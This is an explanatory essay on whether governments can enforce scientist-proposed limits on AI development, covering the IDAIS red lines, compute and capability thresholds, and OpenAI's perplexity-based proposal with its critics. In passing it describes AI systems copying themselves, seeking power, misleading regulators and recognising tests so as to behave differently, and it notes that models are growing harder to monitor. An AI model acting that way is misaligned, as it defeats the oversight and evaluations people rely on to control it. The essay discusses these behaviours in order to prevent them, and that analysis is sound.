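# Can political bodies be trusted to enforce limits on AI development set by scientists?

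## What does it take for a scientific limit to be enforced?

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits on model development and not cross them until researchers can better understand and monitor how the models behave. His essay, which OpenAI published, did not say who would enforce the limits. The company returned to the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which did not name an enforcer either.

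A safety limit forbids building or using a technology in a specified way, either permanently or until a stated condition is met. A red line is a safety limit meant to be absolute, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. Scientists have proposed safety limits for many technologies but seldom have the power to enforce them. Political bodies have that power: legislatures, governments, regulators and the organisations that states set up by treaty.

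### What there is to limit

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. In Pachocki's simplified account, developers build a large computer and use it to pretrain the model, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of data. They then adapt it, such as by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding outputs that succeed at a task. Most of the model's abilities come from pretraining, and developers find it hard to predict which abilities will appear, so a limit on AI has to cover dangers that nobody has yet observed.

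A limit can apply to a model's training, which is everything that shapes the model, or to its deployment, which means releasing it to the public or using it inside the company. A limit on training takes effect before the dangerous model exists, so nobody can test the model at that point. A limit on deployment lets testers examine a finished model, but by then someone could steal it, and the developer's own staff may already be using it. One such internal use is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement.

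Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Computing on that scale requires buildings full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can notice it more easily than most of what a software company does.

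Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models and know the most about them. National regulators have legal powers to demand documents from firms, fine them or, where the law allows, take a product off the market. Safety institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test models and study their dangers, but a bad test result does not by itself oblige a developer to act. International organisations have the powers that states give them by treaty. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Independent evaluators are people or bodies outside the developer that test its models or inspect its safety practices. They may work for any of these groups or for none.

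### Six steps from a finding to a penalty

A limit that works passes through six steps:

1. Experts state the limit.
2. A political body adopts it.
3. Someone monitors what the firms or states under it are doing.
4. Someone rules that a breach has occurred.
5. Someone imposes a sanction.
6. Experts and the political body revise the limit as knowledge changes.

In an invented example, doctors and chemists in a mountain valley find that asthma admissions climb on days when the local smelter emits more than 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, so they recommend a cap of 10 tonnes a day. To state a limit, experts need evidence of where harm begins and a quantity that other people can measure. They can fail by disagreeing, by depending on the smelter for their income, or by leaving out something essential. For example, "Keep emissions at a safe level" would give an inspector nothing to check. Pachocki's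 proposal was still incomplete in this respect, because he specified neither the initial limit nor when it might take effect (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

The regional parliament then takes up the recommendation. It needs a majority, legal authority over the smelter and a text precise enough to apply. The smelter employs 900 people, so after some months of argument the parliament settles on 12 tonnes instead of 10, starting in two years. Political bodies commonly weaken or delay limits in this way. They can also adopt limits that have no legal force. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common industry standard*.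 Nobody can enforce it in court. Some developers have asked for binding laws. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation to bind his own company, Anthropic, and its rivals, though only a legislature can turn them into law.

Adoption also determines much of what inspectors can do later. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, Woolf (2011) describes how negotiators write "collateral constraints" into a treaty alongside the main limit. A party may have to keep its restricted weapons at specified sites, share data about them and not interfere when the other side collects information. The smelter law needs a similar clause giving inspectors the right to enter the site, because without it nobody can check whether the smelter is complying with the cap.

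Monitoring relies on inspectors, instruments or the firm's own reports. It takes access, equipment, money and people who can interpret the data. In the valley, the environment agency relies on a chimney gauge that belongs to the smelter and breaks down in the busiest week of the year. Even a working gauge would miss sulphur that leaves through a second chimney. A second source of data, such as an air sampler in the village, would make it riskier for the smelter to fake a breakdown or use another chimney. For AI, the difficulty is often access. The Common Dreams article *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown...* (2026) reports that Amodei's plan includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. Only someone inside the company can see whether its researchers have started early. Amodei therefore also asks for embedded evaluators,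 outsiders who work within a developer with access like that of its employees.

Next, someone has to decide what the information means. Suppose the gauge shows 12.6 tonnes and is accurate to within 5 per cent. The true figure lies between about 12.0 and 13.2 tonnes, and at the bottom of that range the smelter has kept to the cap. More chemistry may narrow the range, but an official still has to choose how much doubt to tolerate. Woolf calls this stage of arms control "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because treaty language can be unclear, some uncertainty remains after every analysis, and political leaders must judge whether an ambiguous activity matters. In the United States, several agencies develop and operate the equipment that detects nuclear activity, while the State Department leads on judging compliance, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation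 and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021). A body that rules on breaches needs expertise, a standard of proof and enough independence to reach an unwelcome finding. It can fail by waiting for a certainty that never comes or by accusing a firm that kept to the limit.

A sanction is a penalty for breaking a limit, such as a fine, a trade restriction or the loss of a licence. Courts, regulators or other states impose it, and they need legal authority and a penalty large enough to deter violations. They rarely begin with a sanction. Woolf describes how a country that suspects a violation first raises its concerns, so that the other side can explain itself or correct the fault. The smelter's owner promises a filter after such a talk but does not install it. The agency can now fine him, but if the fine is smaller than the profit on the extra copper, he will pay it and carry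 on. It can also close the plant, but that would put 900 people out of work in a region that votes next spring. Amodei's plan would give government the authority to block models that fail independent safety tests, and a government that used this authority would face a similar problem on a larger scale.

Finally, a limit can become outdated. Five years on, the doctors find that children fall ill at 8 tonnes, while the owner points to a new filter and asks for a higher cap. Revision requires continued measurement, a procedure for reopening the question and a political body willing to do so. The limit can stay the same after the evidence has changed, or be loosened because the owner has lobbied for it. OpenAI wants limits on AI to be "evolving", so that they can shift as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow. Such limits could change because of better knowledge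 or commercial pressure, so much depends on who decides that confidence has increased. Slow revision can also interrupt enforcement. The 1991 START treaty on US and Russian nuclear weapons expired in December 2009, and its successor came into force in February 2011, so for 14 months neither treaty's inspections were in force.

### Monitoring, verification and compliance

The smelter example also helps to separate three terms that people often confuse. Monitoring is collecting information about what a state or firm is doing, such as the reading on the gauge. Verification is using that information to judge whether the state or firm is keeping to an agreed limit. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification in much the same way, so the term includes both monitoring and judgement. Compliance is behaviour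 that keeps to the limit, which here depends on how much sulphur actually leaves the site.

Any of these can occur without the others. The smelter may stay under 12 tonnes with no inspector watching. It may also pass every inspection while exceeding the cap with emissions from the second chimney, and UNIDIR warns that a state in breach may use verification to claim a "clean bill of health". If the price of copper collapses and the owner halves production, the smelter complies even though the cap had no effect. A long record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that enforcement works, unless someone can show that the firm would otherwise have exceeded the limit.

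UNIDIR states that verification cannot substitute for credible enforcement and can do little to deter a party that does not mind getting caught. Verification also does not legally apply to states that never joined the agreement, so it would not cover countries that refuse an AI limit others accept.

### What it means to trust a political body

A breach is penalized only if all five steps work, from the statement of the limit to the sanction. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). But the steps are not independent, because the same government often passes the law, pays the inspectors, appoints the people who rule on breaches and collects the fine. Most of the steps tend to work when that government wants the limit to hold, but several can fail together when it doesn't, and it may never have to announce that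 it has given up the limit.

Trusting a political body can mean believing that it is willing to act, that it is able to act, or that it will remain willing and able when acting requires sacrifices. People who disagree about governments and AI are often talking about different kinds of trust.

Branches of the same government can differ in their willingness to limit AI. In November 2026, President Trump opposed broad restrictions on AI development. The Democrats had just made large gains in Congress, and some lawmakers were discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A new American limit would ordinarily need the support of both Congress and the president, or a majority in Congress large enough to override a veto.

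The ability to enforce a limit depends on legal powers, staff, instruments and access, and a willing legislature does not automatically get them. The National Academies recount how Congress ordered the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that funds most research on detecting nuclear weapons programmes, to write a plan for monitoring their spread. The agency sent two pages, then four when Congress asked again. Congress's own auditors found that both versions lacked the required detail, and that a longer plan, delivered in 2018, still left out future costs and funding needs. The National Academies also warn that large swings in funding drive away skilled people, who cannot be replaced quickly. With AI, the systems being monitored also change. OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so a regulator could become less able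 to enforce a limit even while its budget rises.

The parliament that voted for the smelter's cap may not enforce it when closing the plant means losing 900 jobs, which is why staying power deserves separate treatment. In AI, enforcing a limit can also mean losing ground to competitors. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and said the competitive harm was real. A government that halted a domestic developer would hear the same complaint about foreign rivals. Amodei asks for legislation but rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

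Governments can abandon a limit even while inspectors are still doing their job. In May 2018 the United States withdrew from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the agreement that capped Iran's nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors, who were still working in Iran, found that by November 2020 it held 12 times as much enriched uranium as the agreement allowed.

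## Which limits have AI scientists proposed, and can they be measured?

IAEA inspectors could show that Iran had exceeded its nuclear limit because they could measure its uranium. AI has no equivalent that is as easy to measure. Scientists have proposed limits on what AI systems do, what they are able to do, how much computation is used to train them and, most recently, how well they predict text. Outsiders can measure some of these much more easily than others, but the easiest to measure are the poorest indicators of danger.

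| What the limit applies to | Example | What an outsider needs to see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour or use | No chatbot poses as a human | A record of what the system did, or a chance to try it |
| Capability | No further development above a set level of hacking skill until safeguards exist | Access to the model and a test that brings out its full ability |
| Training compute | Developers register every training run above a set number of operations | Chip counts, electricity use or the developer's records |
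| Prediction error | No model scores below a set log-perplexity until monitoring improves | The model as it stood after pretraining, and a text it has never seen |

### The Beijing red lines

On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. On the second day, the scientists presented a set of red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the hosts' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

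The text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains five prohibitions:

- No AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
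- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other four lines.

An inspector would struggle with "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" for the same reason the valley's inspector could do nothing with "a safe level" of emissions. A dollar figure would make the line on cyberattacks measurable, but it is harder to think of a figure that would do this for the line on power.

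Three of the five lines concern what a system is *able* to do. A model can cross such a line without harming anyone, so a year without incidents would not show that developers had respected it. Someone has to test for the ability. Testing for copying is fairly simple. Testers put the model on an isolated computer with its own files and see whether it can install itself on a second machine. Self-improvement is harder to assess. Suppose engineers approve a research programme, an AI system designs the experiments and writes the code, and the engineers sign off on the finished successor. The engineers have approved the work, but people could dispute whether they assisted with it.

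A model that has crossed the line on deception can also cause regulators to misread the results of tests for the other four lines.

The scientists in Beijing knew their list was unfinished. They called for methods to make the lines testable before any system came close to crossing them, and they put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a system will not cross a line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a later text from the same dialogues, adds that developers should make this case to the authorities of their own country. Officials would then judge whether the developer's evidence is good enough instead of having to discover a breach themselves. That is more manageable, but it still requires a standard for "good enough", and the tests are still being developed. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders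 sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the scientists were still asking for robust evaluation capacities, among other things, at their fifth meeting, which produced a declaration on cyber and biological misuse.

### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025 two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Pachocki and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The signatories urged governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

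They did not commit to any particular line. The organisers want scientists and diplomats to define the lines, and they offer examples covering both uses of AI and the behaviour of AI systems. Some of these would be much easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone with an internet connection can test whether a chatbot claims to be human, but hardly anyone can see whether a nuclear power has handed launch decisions to software. Another example would prohibit systems that nobody can switch off once humans have lost control of them, but a successful shutdown test shows only that the operators can stop a system while they still control it.

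For enforcement, the organisers imagine a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems and punish violations, and a technical body modelled on the IAEA. For 2026 they hoped only that, by December, the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. Even then, a treaty that inspectors could enforce would be a long way off.

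The campaign got diplomats talking. In six months it held six workshops in five countries, and the organisers report that the same six dangers came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He spoke at a summit in Barbados, where President Macron of France announced that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security. Macron wanted countries to make market access conditional on agreement with its principles, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*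 reports. The Beijing scientists had proposed a similar measure in 2024.

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons, one of the six dangers, for more than a decade. Two days before Guterres spoke, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on them by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. States have moved slowly on a danger they already understand fairly well, so an enforceable agreement covering all six by 31 December looks very unlikely.

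### Thresholds for capability and compute

Companies have gone further than governments in tying red lines to tests. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable without safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model acquires them. If a model reaches OpenAI's critical level of hacking ability, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* regard such thresholds as early versions of red lines, but point out that each company has its own definitions, which would need to be harmonised and strengthened.

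Testers check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by giving it a safe version of the dangerous task, such as breaking into a practice network. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is less informative, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested. He also notes that tests go out of date quickly: it would make little sense to try GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on most modern benchmarks, and GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks of GPT-2's day. An agreement that names a specific test may therefore need a new one within a few years.

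Training compute avoids these difficulties. The developer can calculate the number of operations before the run begins, and an official can check the calculation without understanding the model. The Beijing scientists wanted governments to register every model and training run above certain compute or capability thresholds. A compute cap would be stricter, forbidding runs above it, and inspectors might check compliance by counting chips.

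A fixed cap on compute becomes looser each year, because better methods produce more capable models from the same compute. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁶ operations, and each year better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. After three years, a developer could obey the cap, pass every inspection and still train a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ operations when the treaty was signed. In November 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, raised this problem when comparing compute with OpenAI's new proposal. Writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, the employee argued that efficiency gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research, so a limit tied to perplexity was a better direction than compute alone.

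### Pachocki's proposal

In his essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki tries to find a number that follows a model's ability however the developer achieved it. The number measures how badly the model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let p₁ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on through a text of N tokens. The log-perplexity L is the average of the negative logarithms:

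L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Log-perplexity (L), which researchers also call cross-entropy loss, is 0 for a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1. For a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity itself is e raised to the power L, so the second model has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

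OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The third column below shows each score converted to the geometric average probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
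| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation; the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.7 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

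The first ChatGPT and a model that produces new mathematics are only ten percentage points apart in the third column. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He extrapolates from recent progress that something important will appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but admits that he does not know what it will be or whether anyone is testing for it.

Pachocki's urgency comes from what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and once it upgraded to the model that scored 0.76, the model solved one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. Models would find ways to train better models, and work on monitoring them would probably not keep up. So far this is mostly a forecast. OpenAI's scores rose steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes most of that to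 long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

He asks developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68–0.7 window, on how to evaluate such models and how to attack one another's arguments that they are safe. He also asks developers to keep to the common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until researchers reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second system reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

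OpenAI's chief scientist expects new abilities to appear within the window, but he does not propose it as the limit. He left open the first limit, its date and which other measurements would count. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters noted he also did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

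Limiting log-perplexity in an agreement has one advantage over relying on a capability test. A developer can measure log-perplexity throughout training and stop before it falls to the limit, whereas developers often discover a dangerous ability only after the model has acquired it.

### Why two equal models can get different scores

Different developers cut text into tokens differently, and log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total error of 80 (the sum of the negative logarithms, before anyone divides by N). The first model's tokenizer, the program that does the cutting, splits the text into 100 tokens, and the second model's tokenizer splits it into 130:

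- First model: 80 / 100 = 0.80 per token
- Second model: 80 / 130 ≈ 0.62 per token

The two models predict the text equally well, but on Pachocki's scale the first would be roughly level with today's models, while the second would already be past the window where he expects transformative new abilities.

The two models can be compared by dividing each one's total error by something they share, such as the number of characters in the text. If the text has 400 characters, each model has an error of 80 / 400 = 0.20 per character. A published score per token can be converted by multiplying it by the number of tokens and dividing by the number of characters. This gives 0.20 for both models: 0.80 × 100 / 400 for one and (80/130) × 130 / 400 for the other. Researchers have known about the problem for years, and *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes two established corrections, one per character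 and one per byte, the unit in which computers store text.

The example is realistic. ZDNet Korea's *GPT보다 싸다던 클로드, 총비용 30% 더 높아* reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from an earlier generation of models, split Python code into 30% more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-4o, mathematical formulas into 21% more, and ordinary English articles into about 16% more. If both had a total error of 80 and OpenAI's model used 100 tokens, Anthropic's would score about 0.62 on code, 0.66 on formulas and 0.69 on articles, so the size of the distortion depends on the kind of text.

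On the day the essay appeared, David Manheim, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that a naive comparison per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. By his account, three people at OpenAI, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting the comparison was not hard. Manheim had already granted that Pachocki's wording leaves room for such an adjustment. He objected equally that someone who wants a common rule in good faith should not leave rivals to explain why it must change to be fair to them.

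OpenAI's staff are right about the mathematics. Microsoft showed how a comparison can work by testing its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's code with OpenAI's permission. It reported a figure of 0.819, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's because the two companies use the same tokenizer. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, also said comparisons with other developers might need bits per byte and different test texts.

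The choice of text is the harder problem, and no division will solve it. A model trained on a lot of code will do better on OpenAI's code than one trained mainly on literature, whatever their general ability. Pachocki warns that a test on code would make GPT-2 and GPT-3 look less capable than they really were, because of their training data. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the code is private. If OpenAI published it, every developer could train on it, which would make the test worthless. A trusted third party could test every company's models on a secret text, but it would need access to each model as it stood after pretraining and to the probability of each token. Companies do not have to give their users either of these.

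### What a cap on perplexity would miss

Zach Stein-Perlman raised most of the other objections in a comment under Manheim's post. He thinks that perplexity is a bad basis for limits and that limiting the creation of capable models is a bad way to slow development.

Stein-Perlman's first concern was that developers could game the cap by making their models score worse. He thinks it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that the developer cares about. The mathematics partly supports this. Suppose a cautious model predicts eight tokens out of ten correctly, with a probability of 0.7 each time, and gives the right token 0.3 in the other two cases. Its log-perplexity is about 0.53. A bolder model predicts nine out of ten correctly with a probability of 0.99, but gives the right token only 0.0001 in the tenth case. Its log-perplexity is about 0.93, which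 is far worse, although it is right more often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes the general point that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy rises enough to justify the confidence. A developer could therefore make its model rashly overconfident on a few tokens and stay within a cap with a better model than the cap was meant to allow.

Manheim partly agreed. He thinks perplexity after pretraining is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but he accepts that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a known text. This is another reason to keep the text secret.

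Stein-Perlman also asked whether OpenAI meant to allow unlimited training after pretraining. I think this is the most damaging objection, and OpenAI's figures support it. Mowshowitz observes that the published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length before answering and became far more capable, nearly all of it through training after pretraining. A cap set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of this progress. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning brings drastic gains that perplexity does not capture, which is presumably why he wants "other measurements" as well. The limit would then depend heavily on those measurements, which are likely to be the capability tests whose weaknesses made a simple number attractive.

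Even the flat part of the curve may not be entirely real. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

A cap on perplexity would stop developers from training better models, but they could still discover how to train them. Stein-Perlman fears that these discoveries would accumulate until someone, such as China, stole them. The pause would then probably end immediately, and the next models would be much better than the last. Barak's summary of the essay suggests that OpenAI sees the same feedback loop, in which better models produce better ideas for improving the next model. Barak thinks it unwise for developers to race through this loop beyond what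 they can monitor and control. The cap would interrupt the loop only at the training step. Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap compute or, as a second choice, require a delay before developers deploy a new model. Manheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules.

Pachocki raises a problem that his critics passed over. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of 0, and nobody knows the lowest score possible. If it is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.80 to 0.70 has eliminated half of the error it could eliminate. If it is 0.30, the same step eliminates a fifth. He expects that near the lowest possible score, small improvements will mean large gains in intelligence, so the people setting successive limits would need to space them more and more closely without knowing how closely.

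### Limits relative to people

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, returned to the subject on 30 November. They kept perplexity as a measure, calling it "our closest approximation of model IQ", and wanted it used "alongside other evaluations". They were slightly more definite than Pachocki about the first threshold, saying that the criteria for going beyond it should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. In the post OpenAI published, they proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

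They still gave no first limit or penalty and assigned no specific role to governments, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Stein-Perlman's last objection also applies to the second principle. He does not think anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and he doubts that anyone will find out soon. If he is right, developers who kept to the rule would wait a very long time or settle for weaker evidence when waiting became too expensive.

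The first principle requires a scale that covers both people and machines. Log-perplexity compares one model with another, and neither Pachocki nor his two colleagues explain what score would correspond to a human, or to something twice as clever. In a message quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the principle "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. He expects monitoring and alignment to hold progress back at first. After that, he wrote, society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

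## Should scientists decide where the limit lies?

Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster, which can help society make the choice that Altman leaves to it. But people can't determine from an estimate alone how much danger to accept in return for the model's benefits.

Imagine that two officials must decide whether a company may release a new model. Scientists tell them that the model will speed up drug research enough to save 300 lives, but has a 0.1% chance of helping someone cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Both officials accept these figures.

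The first official gives every life the same weight. A 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths, which is fewer than 300, so she allows the release. She would allow it at any chance below 300 / 100,000, or 0.3%. The second official gives a death in a disaster ten times the weight, because a disaster that large would also cripple hospitals and governments and because its victims never agreed to the risk. His limit is 300 / (10 × 100,000), or 0.03%, so he refuses the release.

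Both officials follow the same rule. If p is the chance of the disaster, D the number of people it would kill, B the number of lives the model would save and w the extra weight on deaths in a disaster, they allow the release when

p < B / (w × D)

Scientists can estimate p, B and D, but w is a moral judgement. The rule also leaves out liberty. When the estimate of p is uncertain, an official who values the company's freedom may want the government to prove that the model is dangerous, while a more cautious one may want the company to prove that it is safe. Experiments can't settle who should bear the burden of proof, and the scientists in Beijing took the cautious side by placing it on developers.

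### Values inside the evidence

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments as part of their work, so they cannot just supply the numbers and leave the values to officials. Scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting something false or rejecting something true *inductive risk*.

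Suppose wrongly calling a model safe is k times as bad as wrongly calling it dangerous. A tester who wants to minimise expected harm should call the model safe only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1 / (k + 1). The threshold is 10% if k is 9, and 1% if k is 99.

Testers usually make this choice by setting a confidence level. Suppose a limit applies to any model that can break into a practice network in more than 15% of attempts. A model tries 20 times and fails every time. The testers can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 14%, which puts it under the limit. If they insist on 99% confidence, they can only say that the rate is below about 21%, so they can't clear the model. Whether 95% is enough depends on what would happen if they cleared a model that was actually over the limit.

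Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to act on them. One finding can inform many decisions, so no single standard of proof suits all of them. A bank choosing software and a government considering a ban may both want to know how well a model can hack, but they have different things to lose. On Jeffrey's account, the testers would report the 20 failures and both confidence levels, and officials would choose which level to use.

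Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1%, again on incomplete evidence. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, adds that the consequences of error also matter earlier, when scientists choose their methods and classify their data. Her examples come from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, where pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which contained tumours.

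AI testers face borderline cases too. Suppose the model got into the network on its twelfth attempt, but only after a tester corrected a typing error in its command. Counting that run as a success raises the upper bound on its success rate, at 95% confidence, from 14% to about 22%, so the model fails the test. The testers could report this decision as well, but a large evaluation involves hundreds of such decisions, and an official would need much of the testers' expertise to judge them.

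Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner's argument is sound. Isaac Levi, for example, held that the scientist's task is to decide what to believe, and that only decisions about how to act require moral values. Jeffrey's advice is useful for setting a safety limit even if Rudner was right, because it leaves the largest moral choice, the acceptable level of risk, to officials whom voters can remove, although smaller moral choices remain hidden in the data.

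### Who knows enough, and who pays them

People who want scientists to set the limit usually argue first that scientists are more competent to do it. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, states that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. But much of that expertise is in private companies, which produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and largely design the safety tests for their own products. Government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Deferring to the people who know the most about frontier models would therefore often mean deferring to employees of the firms that the limit is supposed to restrain.

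Pachocki, Altman and Amodei all have this conflict of interest. Each of their companies would benefit from a limit that slowed its rivals more than itself, and a strict limit could also keep out newcomers who cannot afford the required safeguards. For example, a cap on perplexity per token would have applied to Anthropic's models before equally good ones from OpenAI. But a limit on their own companies would be expensive, so proposing one is some evidence that they are sincere. Their warnings could still be true, but their conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else check their data and set the threshold.

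Scientists may also look further ahead than politicians, who have to win the next election. This matters most when the harm is decades away. The feedback loop that worries Pachocki could begin as soon as 2027, while many of today's leaders are still in office, so scientists' longer view may matter less for AI than for climate change.

Tenured professors do not need campaign donations, which gives them some protection from lobbying. But the AI industry employs many of the field's leading researchers, so it can influence expert opinion without lobbying.

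The main argument against letting scientists set the limit is that nobody elected them, so voters cannot remove them if they set it too low and delay a cure, or too high and permit a disaster. Their expertise also covers only part of the decision. Someone who can estimate the chance that a model will escape its operators' control has no special knowledge of how to weigh that chance against faster medical research or a company's freedom.

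### When the experts disagree

It is even harder for political bodies to defer to experts who reject each other's premises. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, and he does not believe that large language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He has commercial interests too, having left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company with a different approach.

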